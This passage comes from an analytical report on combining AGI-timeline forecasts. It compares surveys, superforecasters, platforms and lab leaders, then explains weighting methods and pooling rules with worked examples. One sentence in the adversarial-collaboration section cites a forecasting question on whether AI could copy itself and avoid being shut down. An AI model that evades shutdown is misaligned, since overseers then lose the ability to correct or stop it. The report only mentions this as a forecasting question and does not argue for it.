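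The superforecasters therefore expected slower growth in the inputs to AI, and some of their forecasts about training computation have already proved wrong. This suggests they lacked knowledge about AI rather than being cautious in general. By 2026 the difference in LEAP had vanished or reversed. Superforecasters may have caught up on AI, or the institute may have recruited different people.

Explaining the evidence to each other doesn't reliably make two groups' forecasts converge. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, into an eight-week debate. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the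 sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

The institute looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might settle the dispute. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of the rest came from different general views of the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

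The two sides agreed on much about how the technology would develop. The median sceptic and the median worried participant gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

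The institute chose these people because they disagreed about catastrophe, so the gap between them is wider than the gap between typical experts and superforecasters. People who agree about 2100 can also expect different dates, since two people with medians of 2035 and 2070 could both give 90% by then. Still, the debate suggests that two people can disagree enormously about AI's future while expecting similar capabilities.

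LEAP's dates depend on commercial release and on the panel's recognition, so different views about how fast capability becomes use can affect them. ESPAI told respondents to ignore adoption, so those views shouldn't affect its dates. Unless many respondents forgot that instruction, the gap between ESPAI and company leaders must have another cause.

A related disagreement about how quickly better AI leads to still better AI affects the date more directly. Sixteen of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues included technical doubts about explosive growth, and computing power came up as a possible limit in 11. The AI Futures Project assumes that automated research speeds up later research, so it forecasts AGI soon after the superhuman AI researcher. Someone who expects a shortage of chips or data to prevent most of that speedup could accept the 2027 milestone and still put AGI in the 2040s.

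### Why a platform crowd lands in between

Metaculus users can read ESPAI's results, company leaders' interviews and the AI Futures Project's posts. Someone who takes all of them seriously will usually end up between them. In January 2025, company leaders expected AGI in two to five years, with a midpoint of 3.5, and ESPAI's HLMI median was 22 years away. A reader who gives a share w to the researchers and combines the two on a ratio scale gets

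3.5^(1 − w) × 22^w

With w at 30%, this comes to about six years, or 2031, which was the Metaculus median at the time. An ordinary average with the same weights would give about nine years. The calculation shows only that a crowd could have reached its date this way. The milestones also differ, and a crowd of mostly AI enthusiasts might have chosen 2031 without looking at a survey.

Forecasters who read both sides don't always end up in the middle. XPT teams cited Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts and noted that other people's dates had recently moved earlier, but the superforecasters' median was still 2060. In 2020 the Metaculus crowd gave a later date than the researchers. Whether the crowd lands in the middle therefore depends on whom it trusts at the time. The Metaculus median moved from 2033 in February 2026 to April 2030 in November. A jump in its daily history after METR published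 on 5 November would be better evidence that the crowd follows insiders.

To the extent that forecasting platform users combine the survey results and lab leaders' predictions they read, a platform forecast that falls between the two is not independent evidence that AGI will arrive between those dates.

### What to do about each explanation

Some explanations for the difference in dates are reasons to adjust a source's curve before pooling or to change its weight in the pool. Others justify neither change, because they describe a real disagreement that the pooled curve should include.

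| Explanation | What supports it | What counts against it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different milestones | Wording and definitions move one group's answers by decades | Large gaps remain on shared or nearly shared questions | Adjust where evidence allows, otherwise report separately |
| Older surveys | ESPAI's median moved 13 years between rounds | Gaps of 17 to 20 years between forecasts of similar age | Adjust, preferably by using a newer round |
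| Private information | METR's findings moved the AI Futures Project to 2027 | The move was small beside the gap, and insiders also disagree about the evidence | More weight for insiders, less as their evidence becomes public |
| Commercial incentives | Companies sharpen their own forecasts in publicity | People with nothing to sell give similar dates, and some incentives favour caution | Less weight for promotional statements, no fixed adjustment |
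| Who joins each group | Lab staff and academics differ, and lab staff describe believers joining | The interviews can't separate selection from experience | Weight, without counting a large like-minded group as many separate opinions |
| Forecasting skill against AI knowledge | XPT superforecasters were later than experts and misjudged computing trends | In LEAP the gap is small and reversed | Neither on its own; use scored accuracy |
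| Pace from capability to use | Two groups agreed on AI's abilities by 2100 but differed by 405 years on its dominance | ESPAI's instructions exclude adoption | Adjust if the question requires use, otherwise neither |

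## Choosing how much weight each source gets

The sources still disagree after an analyst has adjusted them for age and milestone, so the analyst has to decide how much weight each one gets in the combined curve. The analyst can weight every source equally, set weights from past accuracy, update them by Bayes' rule as questions resolve, or choose them by judgement. The evidence for each method comes from other subjects or from short-term questions about AI.

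### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In theory, equal weights are rarely the best ones. Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances of the forecasters' errors, and let 1 be a column of ones. The weights with the smallest expected squared error are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

When the errors are independent, this gives each forecaster a weight proportional to one divided by the variance of their errors. Suppose one forecaster's dates typically miss by 10 years and another's by 12. The best weights are 59% and 41%, and the weighted average then typically misses by 7.7 years. Equal weights are almost as accurate, with a typical miss of 7.8 years. But an analyst who estimates the weights from a handful of past results could easily arrive at 85% and 15%, which would raise the typical miss to 8.7 years.

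Equal weights often produce more accurate combined forecasts than estimated weights, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier work showing that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that the usual explanations cover only single-number forecasts scored by squared error, so they apply less directly to probability curves.

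Simple averages also do well in practice. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of research in *Forecast combinations* and conclude that simple combinations are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data, and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall.

These results assume that the analyst has already left out the weak sources. The Forecasting Research Institute also gave the XPT's questions to a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is ten times the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups, so excluding a clearly weak source can matter far more than adjusting the weights of the rest. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman describe a compromise that works well in practice, giving equal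 weight to the best performers and none to everyone else.

### Weights from past accuracy

Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-developed method for turning past accuracy into weights. Each expert answers the question of interest and about ten calibration questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) sets out the two scores that determine the weight.

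The calibration score tests whether the true answers fall where the expert's quantiles imply. The quantiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these shares p and the observed shares s. With n questions, the score is

C = 1 − F(2n · Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i))

where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

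Suppose Dana and Erik each answer ten questions with a median and a 90% range. The true answers all fall inside Dana's ranges, five on each side of her medians, and her calibration score is 0.55. For Erik, three true answers fall below his ranges, three fall above, and four fall inside, two on each side of his medians. His score is about 0.002, so on calibration alone he gets roughly one three-hundredth of Dana's weight.

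The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes an interval 20% wider than the one that just covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and works out the share u_i of it that lies in each of the expert's four intervals. The score for that question is

Σ p_i ln(p_i / u_i)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Information scores differ much less between experts than calibration scores do, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by sounding precise.

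In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on 33 professionally commissioned studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Their combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. The gain came from narrower ranges, since calibration on the unseen questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. In a study from San Diego, performance weighting scored less than half as well as equal weighting.

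Cooke developed performance weighting, and other researchers have found weaker results for it. Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

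Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands equally often on each side. Weights based on these results are equal, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining results favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the tail that was removed. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%. The objection is sound, but Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, still describe the merits of performance weights as disputed.

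The economists' results probably differ from Cooke's because professional economists predicting the same quarter's growth are much more alike than the experts in Colson and Cooke's panels. In those panels, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, so the weights could reflect large differences between experts. The number of questions also matters, because the experts' weights varied widely until Colson and Cooke used about 70% of the calibration questions.

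The gain from performance weights also depends on the method they are compared with. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reported that combining experts' whole distributions with equal weights improved on averaging their medians by 46%. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65%, so most of the gain came from using whole distributions.

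Analysts can't yet use the classical model to compare AGI forecasts from researchers, platforms, superforecasters and company leaders, because these groups haven't all answered the same calibration questions. The model could work within LEAP, whose panelists answer many of the same short-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may show which experts update best on new evidence, which would be another basis for weights. Even with a shared panel, a few questions won't be enough. In a study of ice sheets that Nane and Cooke analysed, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

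### Updating on the four XPT results

Bayes' rule needs no minimum number of questions. The analyst starts with odds on which of two groups has the better picture of AI progress, and multiplies them by how much more probability one group gave to what happened:

new odds = old odds × (probability from group A / probability from group B)

In the XPT, the domain experts gave the score AI reached on the MATH benchmark 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The ratios were 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the four results were independent, the analyst could multiply the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four reflect the same surprise, the analyst should use a typical ratio once, such as their geometric mean of 2.8, or about 3 to 1.

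The table starts from even odds and applies the resulting weights to forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The AI experts put the chance at 46% and the superforecasters at 20.5%.

| Treatment of the four results | Odds for the experts | Experts' weight | Combined chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 to 1 | 50% | 33% |
| One shared surprise | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 39% |
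| Four independent surprises | 65 to 1 | 98% | 46% |

Multiplying all four ratios assumes the superforecasters considered the four results independent, which they never said. Their four probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, so the calculation treats them as having called this combination of results almost impossible. But anyone who thought in 2022 that language models might improve very quickly would have expected high scores on all the tests together. In the extreme case, where an AI good enough for Olympiad gold was bound to reach the other three scores too, the chance of all four results is the chance of the gold medal, where the ratio was 3.7. The same advances in language models probably did produce most of the four results, so odds of about 3 to 1 are much nearer the truth than 65 to 1.

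Even the 3 to 1 odds apply only to the claim that the experts had the better picture of AI progress from 2022 to 2025. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so an analyst testing whether specialists forecast better in general would get odds close to 1 to 1.

Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about a date decades away, which depends on things these results don't test, such as whether high scores lead to systems that can do most jobs and whether chips or energy run short. The 2022 forecasts are also out of date. In LEAP's 2026 round, the superforecasters' median date was three years earlier than the experts', so giving superforecasters less weight for underestimating progress in 2022 would now push the combined date later.

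### Sources that share their errors

Five sources that agree are much weaker evidence than they seem if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

v · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent forecasts would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasts the n correlated ones are worth:

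n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. Adding more equally correlated sources hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

Nobody can measure r for AGI forecasts until some of them resolve, but other fields give an idea of its size. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. Averaging ever more forecasts cut the squared error only to about 60% of a single economist's for inflation and about 80% for growth. Under the formula above, these limits equal r, so r is about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for growth. Most of the benefit came from the first five forecasters.

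In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found a lower average correlation, 0.39, between experts in 40 panels from many fields. Cooke measured the correlation between the points in each expert's distribution where the true answer fell, which is slightly different from r, so the figure is only a rough guide. At 0.39, the 1,714 researchers who gave HLMI forecasts in ESPAI's 2023 survey would be worth about 2.6 independent ones. Weighting sources by how many people they include would therefore be a serious mistake, because ESPAI would far outweigh every other source.

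Correlated errors also change how much weight each source should get. Suppose three sources are equally accurate, two of them have errors correlated at 0.8, and the third is independent. The best weights are then about 26% for each of the correlated sources and 47% for the independent one, instead of equal weights. Samotsvety and Metaculus are an obvious pair to treat this way because their forecasters overlap.

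The same adjustment gives a middle answer for the XPT results. Four results with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent results, and raising the typical ratio of 2.8 to the power 1.4 gives odds of roughly 4 to 1. This is only an approximation, because it applies a formula for averages to odds, but it shows that the odds stay far below 65 to 1 even when the results are moderately independent.

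AI models are a possible new source of AGI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on the institute's test. But the models' AGI dates may add little independent evidence, because their training data probably includes many of the surveys, essays and platform forecasts that an analyst would combine them with.

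### Whether to trust researchers, forecasters or lab leaders

The case for giving weight to AI researchers is that they understand what they are forecasting. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the consultancy Arb, suggest that expertise may help more in a complex field like machine learning, because predicting new abilities takes some understanding of how the systems work. The four XPT results fit that view, but Leech and Yagudin were only 40% confident in it and wrote before those results came in.

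The main objection to relying on researchers is that doing research and forecasting a whole field are separate skills. 80,000 Hours notes that a person can publish papers by specialising in one kind of algorithm without being good at judging broad trends. In 2022, ESPAI respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Researchers' defenders can reply that the XPT superforecasters, who had proven forecasting skill, underestimated AI progress even more. This is a fair reason to rate researchers above superforecasters on AI, but it doesn't make the researchers' dates reliable.

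Trained forecasters have public records, so anyone can find the good ones. Leech and Yagudin argue in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) that even if the best expert beats the average forecaster, a policymaker may not know who the best expert is, and so may be choosing between a top forecaster and an average expert. Forecasters are also freer to say what they think than specialists whose employers or funders have a stake in the answer.

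The evidence that trained forecasters beat experts is thin, though. The 30% claim about US intelligence analysts comes from comparing the analysts' internal prediction market with a pool that included thousands of ordinary forecasters. The organisers weighted the pool's forecasts by each person's past accuracy and other traits, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. In a like-for-like comparison, the forecasters' advantage was about 10%, which wasn't statistically significant, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, acknowledges that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst in that study.

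The comparison is even weaker evidence about domain experts. One reader of Leech and Yagudin's review pointed out that the analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialities, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble. The one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts found an advantage of only about 3%. The review's modest conclusions are more credible because Yagudin helps to lead Samotsvety and has reason to want forecasters to look good.

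Defenders of forecasters can reply that even a small advantage counts, and that an analyst doesn't have to choose between forecasters and experts. In a project covering 217 questions on infectious disease, people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. Those experts had volunteered to forecast, so training may explain less of the result than it seems to. Still, the result suggests giving extra weight to AI specialists whose past forecasts have been scored, where an analyst can find them.

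Lab leaders can see evidence that others can't, and people with secret information sometimes forecast better than a skilled crowd. For example, US intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as notable from early December 2021 and later as very high, but Metaculus users didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

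Company leaders, unlike intelligence agencies, have a commercial interest in what they predict, and they seldom give probabilities that anyone could score. But Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, which is a reason to give their forecasts some weight for the next year or two, when their access to unreleased models is most informative. Private results from 2026 are much weaker evidence about whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2055, so it makes sense to give their forecasts less weight for later years.

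### Weights chosen by judgement

Most people who combine AGI forecasts choose the weights by judgement, as Epoch AI's staff did for its review. Giving every group some weight, as Todd did, avoids ignoring one that turns out to be right, but readers can't check or repeat the calculation without knowing the weights.

Weights based on judgement are easier to defend when several people choose them separately and write down their reasons. In the Delphi method, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and arguments, and then revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity helps to stop a senior colleague's opinion from deciding the result. Researchers have used the method to forecast AI's development in health care and manufacturing, and the same procedure would work for choosing weights.

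Fame is a poor reason to give a source a large weight. Cooke reports in Resources magazine that experts with more citations or higher status don't forecast better. An essay by a well-known scientist should get no more weight than the same argument from someone unknown, unless the scientist has a better forecasting record.

The evidence on AGI sources supports only modest differences in weight. The XPT's results favor one group over another by odds of about 3 to 1, but they cover only short-term AI questions from one period, and the advantage may have disappeared since. An analyst who gives one serious source ten times the weight of another should explain why. A sensible starting point is to weight groups of related sources equally, then repeat the calculation with two or three times the weight on whichever group the analyst trusts most.

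### Correcting a known bias before weighting

The formula for the best weights assumes that each forecast is unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too early as too late by any given amount. Giving a biased source less weight only reduces the effect of its bias. Suppose one forecaster always gives dates four years too early and now says 2030, while an equally reliable forecaster with no bias says 2034. Adding four years to the first forecast makes both 2034. If the analyst instead cuts the biased forecaster's weight to 25%, the average is 2033. Only a weight of zero would remove the error, but it would also discard the evidence that the two forecasters agree.

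A biased source can even be the best one available. Nane and Cooke invent two weather forecasters, here called Fay and Gus, who each make 1,000 forecasts. When Fay says 5%, it rains on 5% of days, and her other forecasts are equally well calibrated. Gus is far too cautious. It rains on only 1% of the days when he gives a chance below 50%, even 45%, and on 99% of the days when he gives a chance above 50%.

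In an example from Nane and Cooke, a calibration test would give a forecaster called Gus almost no weight. But his average Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.17 for another forecaster, Fay, and lower is better. If the analyst replaced all his forecasts below 50% with 1% and all those above 50% with 99%, his score would fall to 0.01. Nane and Cooke use the example to criticise the Brier score for rewarding a badly calibrated forecaster, but it also shows how much accuracy an analyst can lose by giving little weight to a source whose forecasts need correcting.

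Correction works for Gus because 1,000 forecasts show exactly how he goes wrong. AGI sources provide much less evidence. Correcting for a survey's age takes only arithmetic, and data sometimes support the conversion between milestones. For company leaders, the best available measure is Todd's finding that the actual time was about twice the promised time in the middle of the range. Applied to a median two years away, this would put the corrected median four years away, with a range of two to six years. Todd's finding is about six-month promises, so applying it to longer forecasts is a stretch, and the analyst should widen the leader's curve as well as move it.

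When the analyst knows the direction of a bias but not its size, as with commercial incentives, lowering the source's weight is better than adjusting its forecast by an arbitrary amount. The analyst should make only one correction for each fault. Moving a leader's date later because companies deliver later than they promise, and then cutting the leader's weight for the same reason, would count the same evidence twice.

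A correction for bias can also become outdated. In the XPT, superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, so shifting all their forecasts in one direction would have made some of them worse. Even a correction limited to AI would be risky now, because LEAP's superforecasters had seen three more years of AI progress. An analyst should measure bias on recent questions about the same subject, and drop the correction once newer results no longer show the bias.

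## Rules for combining several probability curves

After choosing the weights, an analyst still has to choose a formula for combining the curves. Suppose three equally weighted sources put the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 at 2%, 40% and 80%. Their average is 40.7% and their median is 40%, but another popular rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 27.5%.

### Six rules and one example

Comparing the rules over all years requires a full probability curve for each source. The example uses the formula applied earlier to company leaders' statements, with b = 2 and time counted from the end of 2026. The median is 7 years away for the early source, 17.1 years for the middle source and 98 years for the late source. The resulting probabilities of AGI by the end of 2040 are 80%, 40% and 2%.

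In the formulas below, F_i(t) is source i's probability of AGI by year t, f_i(t) is its probability of AGI in year t itself, T_i(p) is the year its curve reaches probability p, and w_i is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and Π means the product of the terms.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of probabilities (linear pool) | F(t) = Σ w_i · F_i(t) |
| Geometric mean of odds | F(t) / (1 − F(t)) = Π [F_i(t) / (1 − F_i(t))]^w_i |
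| Logarithmic pool | f(t) = Π f_i(t)^w_i, divided by its total over all years |
| Median | F(t) = the middle value of the F_i(t) |
| Average of years | T(p) = Σ w_i · T_i(p) |
| Extremizing | F*(t) / (1 − F*(t)) = [F(t) / (1 − F(t))]^d, with d above 1 |

Extremizing takes a curve that another rule has pooled and pushes its probabilities away from 50%. In the table below, it starts from the geometric mean of odds, with d = 1.5.

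| | Chance by 2040 | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early source | 80% | 2031 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Middle source | 40% | 2036 | 2044 | 2056 |
| Late source | 2% | 2083 | 2124 | 2196 |
| **Weighted average** | 40.7% | 2034 | 2046 | 2094 |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 27.5% | 2040 | 2049 | 2066 |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 34.2% | 2037 | 2048 | 2070 |
| **Median** | 40% | 2036 | 2044 | 2056 |
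| **Average of years** | 10.6% | 2050 | 2067 | 2097 |
| **Extremized geometric mean** | 18.9% | 2042 | 2049 | 2059 |

With the same sources and weights, the pooled median date ranges from 2044 to 2067 depending on the combination rule. The 75% date varies more, from 2056 to 2097.

### The weighted average

The linear pool is the most common rule, and Wang and colleagues trace it back to at least 1961. Its main advantage over the other rules in the table is that it guarantees probabilities still add up after pooling. In the example, the pooled chance of AGI is 41% by 2040 and 62% by 2060, which leaves 21% for the years from 2041 to 2060. Averaging each source's own probability for those twenty years would also give 21%.

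The main fault of the weighted average is underconfidence. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that averaging two or more different forecasts that are each calibrated always gives an uncalibrated one. Suppose two people each see a different one of two coin tosses, and an event has a 90% chance if both coins land heads, 50% if one does and 10% if neither does. Anyone who sees heads should say 70%, because the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. This forecast is calibrated, since over many rounds the event happens 70% of the time when that person sees heads. When both people see heads, both say 70% and their average is also 70%, but the true chance is 90%.

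The average fails here because each person has evidence the other lacks, and averaging can't combine it. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) points out that it would be better to pool the evidence itself, and quotes an older list of obstacles to doing so, which includes "company confidentiality". METR ran into that obstacle when Anthropic redacted its report.

A probability curve is underconfident when its spread is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that a linear pool of calibrated sources is underconfident by an amount proportional to how much the sources differ. In the example, the weighted average puts the 75% date more than eight times as far away as the 25% date, compared with three times for each source alone.

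The extra width helps when the sources are overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan offer this as one reason for the rule's long success. AGI forecasters may well be overconfident, judging by the low probabilities XPT participants gave to AI results that later happened.

Statisticians can correct the pooled curve's width by applying a second formula, such as the beta transformation, with settings fitted to past outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan used the beta transformation successfully on share prices and on daily temperatures in Seattle. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), a correction fitted once fixes only the pool's average error over the sample, so it can go out of date. This kind of correction can't be fitted for AGI forecasts because there are no past outcomes to use.

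One careless source can also dominate a weighted average. If nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying.

### The geometric mean of odds and the logarithmic pool

In the example, the geometric mean of odds converts 2%, 40% and 80% to odds of 1/49, 2/3 and 4. Their product is 0.054, and the cube root gives odds of 0.379, or a probability of 27.5%. This is well below the average of the three probabilities because the rule gives more influence to probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the late source's 2% is more extreme than the early source's 80%.

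For a single yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool and the geometric mean of odds are the same rule. For whole curves they differ, because the logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities for each year and rescales the results, while the geometric mean of odds treats "by 2040" and "by 2041" as separate questions. The logarithmic pool gives a 34.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2040 if it works year by year, but 27.5% if it uses only two periods, before and after that date. Analysts who use the logarithmic pool therefore have to state how finely they divide time.

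Both rules are attractive because, when every source accepts a piece of evidence, they give the same result whether the analyst updates the sources before or after pooling them. Suppose news arrives that is twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2040 as it is otherwise. Each source doubles its odds, so the three probabilities become 4%, 57% and 89%. The geometric mean of odds also doubles, to 0.758, a probability of 43.1%, in either order. The weighted average gives 50.0% if the analyst updates first and 57.8% if the analyst pools first. Statisticians call rules that are unaffected by the order "externally Bayesian", and Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, broadly speaking, only weighted geometric means qualify.

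Critics answer that the order should matter if the weights stay fixed. The news was more likely on the early source's view than on the late source's, so the early source should now get more weight. An analyst who updates the weights by Bayes' rule, in proportion to the probability each source gave the news, gets 57.8% from the weighted average in either order. The geometric mean treats all three sources as equally credible before and after the news, so it ignores the evidence the news provides about their credibility.

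The order of steps also matters when correcting for a forecast's age. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI. If the analyst corrects each curve for the years that have passed and then averages them, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 37.3%. Averaging first and then correcting gives 34.1%, because this reduces the weight of the early source, which had put a 25% chance on AGI arriving in those years. The logarithmic pool, applied year by year, gives 30.4% in either order. With the weighted average, pooling first and then correcting is more consistent, provided all the forecasts are from the same date.

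The geometric mean of odds treats evidence well, but the probabilities it produces don't add up consistently. In the example, it gives a 27.5% chance of AGI by 2040 and 69.1% by 2060, which implies 41.6% for 2041 to 2060. Pooling the same three sources' probabilities for 2041 to 2060 directly gives 18.6%, although both figures should be the chance of the same event. Applying the logarithmic pool year by year avoids this contradiction because it produces one set of probabilities that add up to 100%.

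Both geometric rules also break down at 0% and 100%. If the late source gave 0.01% instead of 2%, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 27.5% to 6%, and at 0% it would be zero whatever the other two sources gave. Either change would lower the weighted average only from 40.7% to 40%. If one source gives 0% and another gives 100%, the geometric mean of odds is undefined.

The geometric mean of odds is unusable on the raw ESPAI answers because a single answer of 0% forces the pooled probability to zero. AI Impacts reports that the median answer for the chance of FAOL within ten years was 0%, so at least half of the people asked that question gave that answer. Tom Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones, and with limits of 10% and 90% the result roughly matched the weighted average. The same happens in the three-source example, where raising the 2% to 10% gives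 a geometric mean of exactly 40%. Adamczewski considers those limits too severe for ESPAI, because the survey itself asked people for the years when the probability would reach 10% and 90%. The limits also have a large effect on the answer, so choosing them amounts to choosing the result.

### The dispute over the geometric mean

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds mainly cite its track record. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues combined forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds got better Brier scores than the average or the median, and an extremized version did best. Supporters then tested the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives each rule's average log score, where lower is better. One column weights all forecasts equally, and the other gives recent forecasts more weight.

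| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Extremized average | 0.399 | 0.355 |
| Extremized geometric mean | 0.391 | 0.350 |

The geometric mean did better than the plain average in both columns. Weighting by recency improved every rule by about 0.04, more than switching from the average to the geometric mean did.

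Their other argument is that averaging loses the information in very low or very high probabilities. The average of 10% and 0.1% is almost the same as the average of 10% and 0.0001%, although the second expert's probability is a thousand times lower in the latter pair. An expert with good inside information may have a sound reason for such an extreme figure, and the pooled result should reflect it.

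*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite and gives an example of the addition problem. Exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each event should get a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. An analyst can rescale the three figures to total 100%, but then the combined probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

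The essay also argues that an extreme probability isn't always a sign of knowledge, and that the rule gives an unreliable source unlimited influence. One bad forecast among many can shift an average of probabilities only a little, because a probability can't go below 0%. But if one forecast's odds are close enough to zero, the geometric mean of the odds will be close to zero too.

The choice of rule can also change decisions. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a precaution that saves $500 million if AGI arrives by a certain year, and two experts put the chance of that at 10% and 0.1%. The average is about 5%, which makes the precaution worth about $25 million, so the government should buy it. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%, which makes it worth about $5 million, less than it costs. If one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, the average gives the correct expected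 value.

Critics argue that the geometric mean beat the average in tests because the forecasters were underconfident. The geometric mean always gives a more extreme result, so it would have scored better even if it had no other merit. The Metaculus table partly supports this explanation. With recency weights, extremizing both rules shrinks the gap between them from 0.022 to 0.005. A small gap remains, but the testers chose the strength of the extremizing on the same questions they scored.

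In the discussion under the essay, a reader described a simulation that favours the geometric mean. Several experts follow the same stream of news, but each stops at a random moment. Those who have seen more news tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more weight does better. The essay's author accepted this as a real argument for the geometric mean. The reader thought that theory settles little here and that only tests in each setting can show which rule is best.

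Some supporters of the geometric mean agree with Epoch AI that the plain average suits models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The choice is less clear for groups of forecasters. Researchers and lab leaders disagree partly because they hold incompatible views of how AI will develop, which favours the average, and partly because they have seen different evidence, which favours the geometric mean.

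When every source gives a probability between 10% and 90%, the two rules usually differ by no more than about three percentage points. The choice between them matters most for early dates, where some sources give 1% or less. The 13-point gap in the example comes almost entirely from the late source's 2%. An analyst with such a low figure should check whether it reflects the source's actual view or only comes from curve fitting.

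### Averaging years

Averaging years means averaging, for each probability, the years in which the sources' curves reach it. It is the easiest rule when the sources publish only a few dates, because the analyst can average the 10%, 50% and 90% dates without drawing any curves. In the example, it puts the median in 2067, more than twenty years after the medians of two of the three sources, because the late source's 98 years raise the average.

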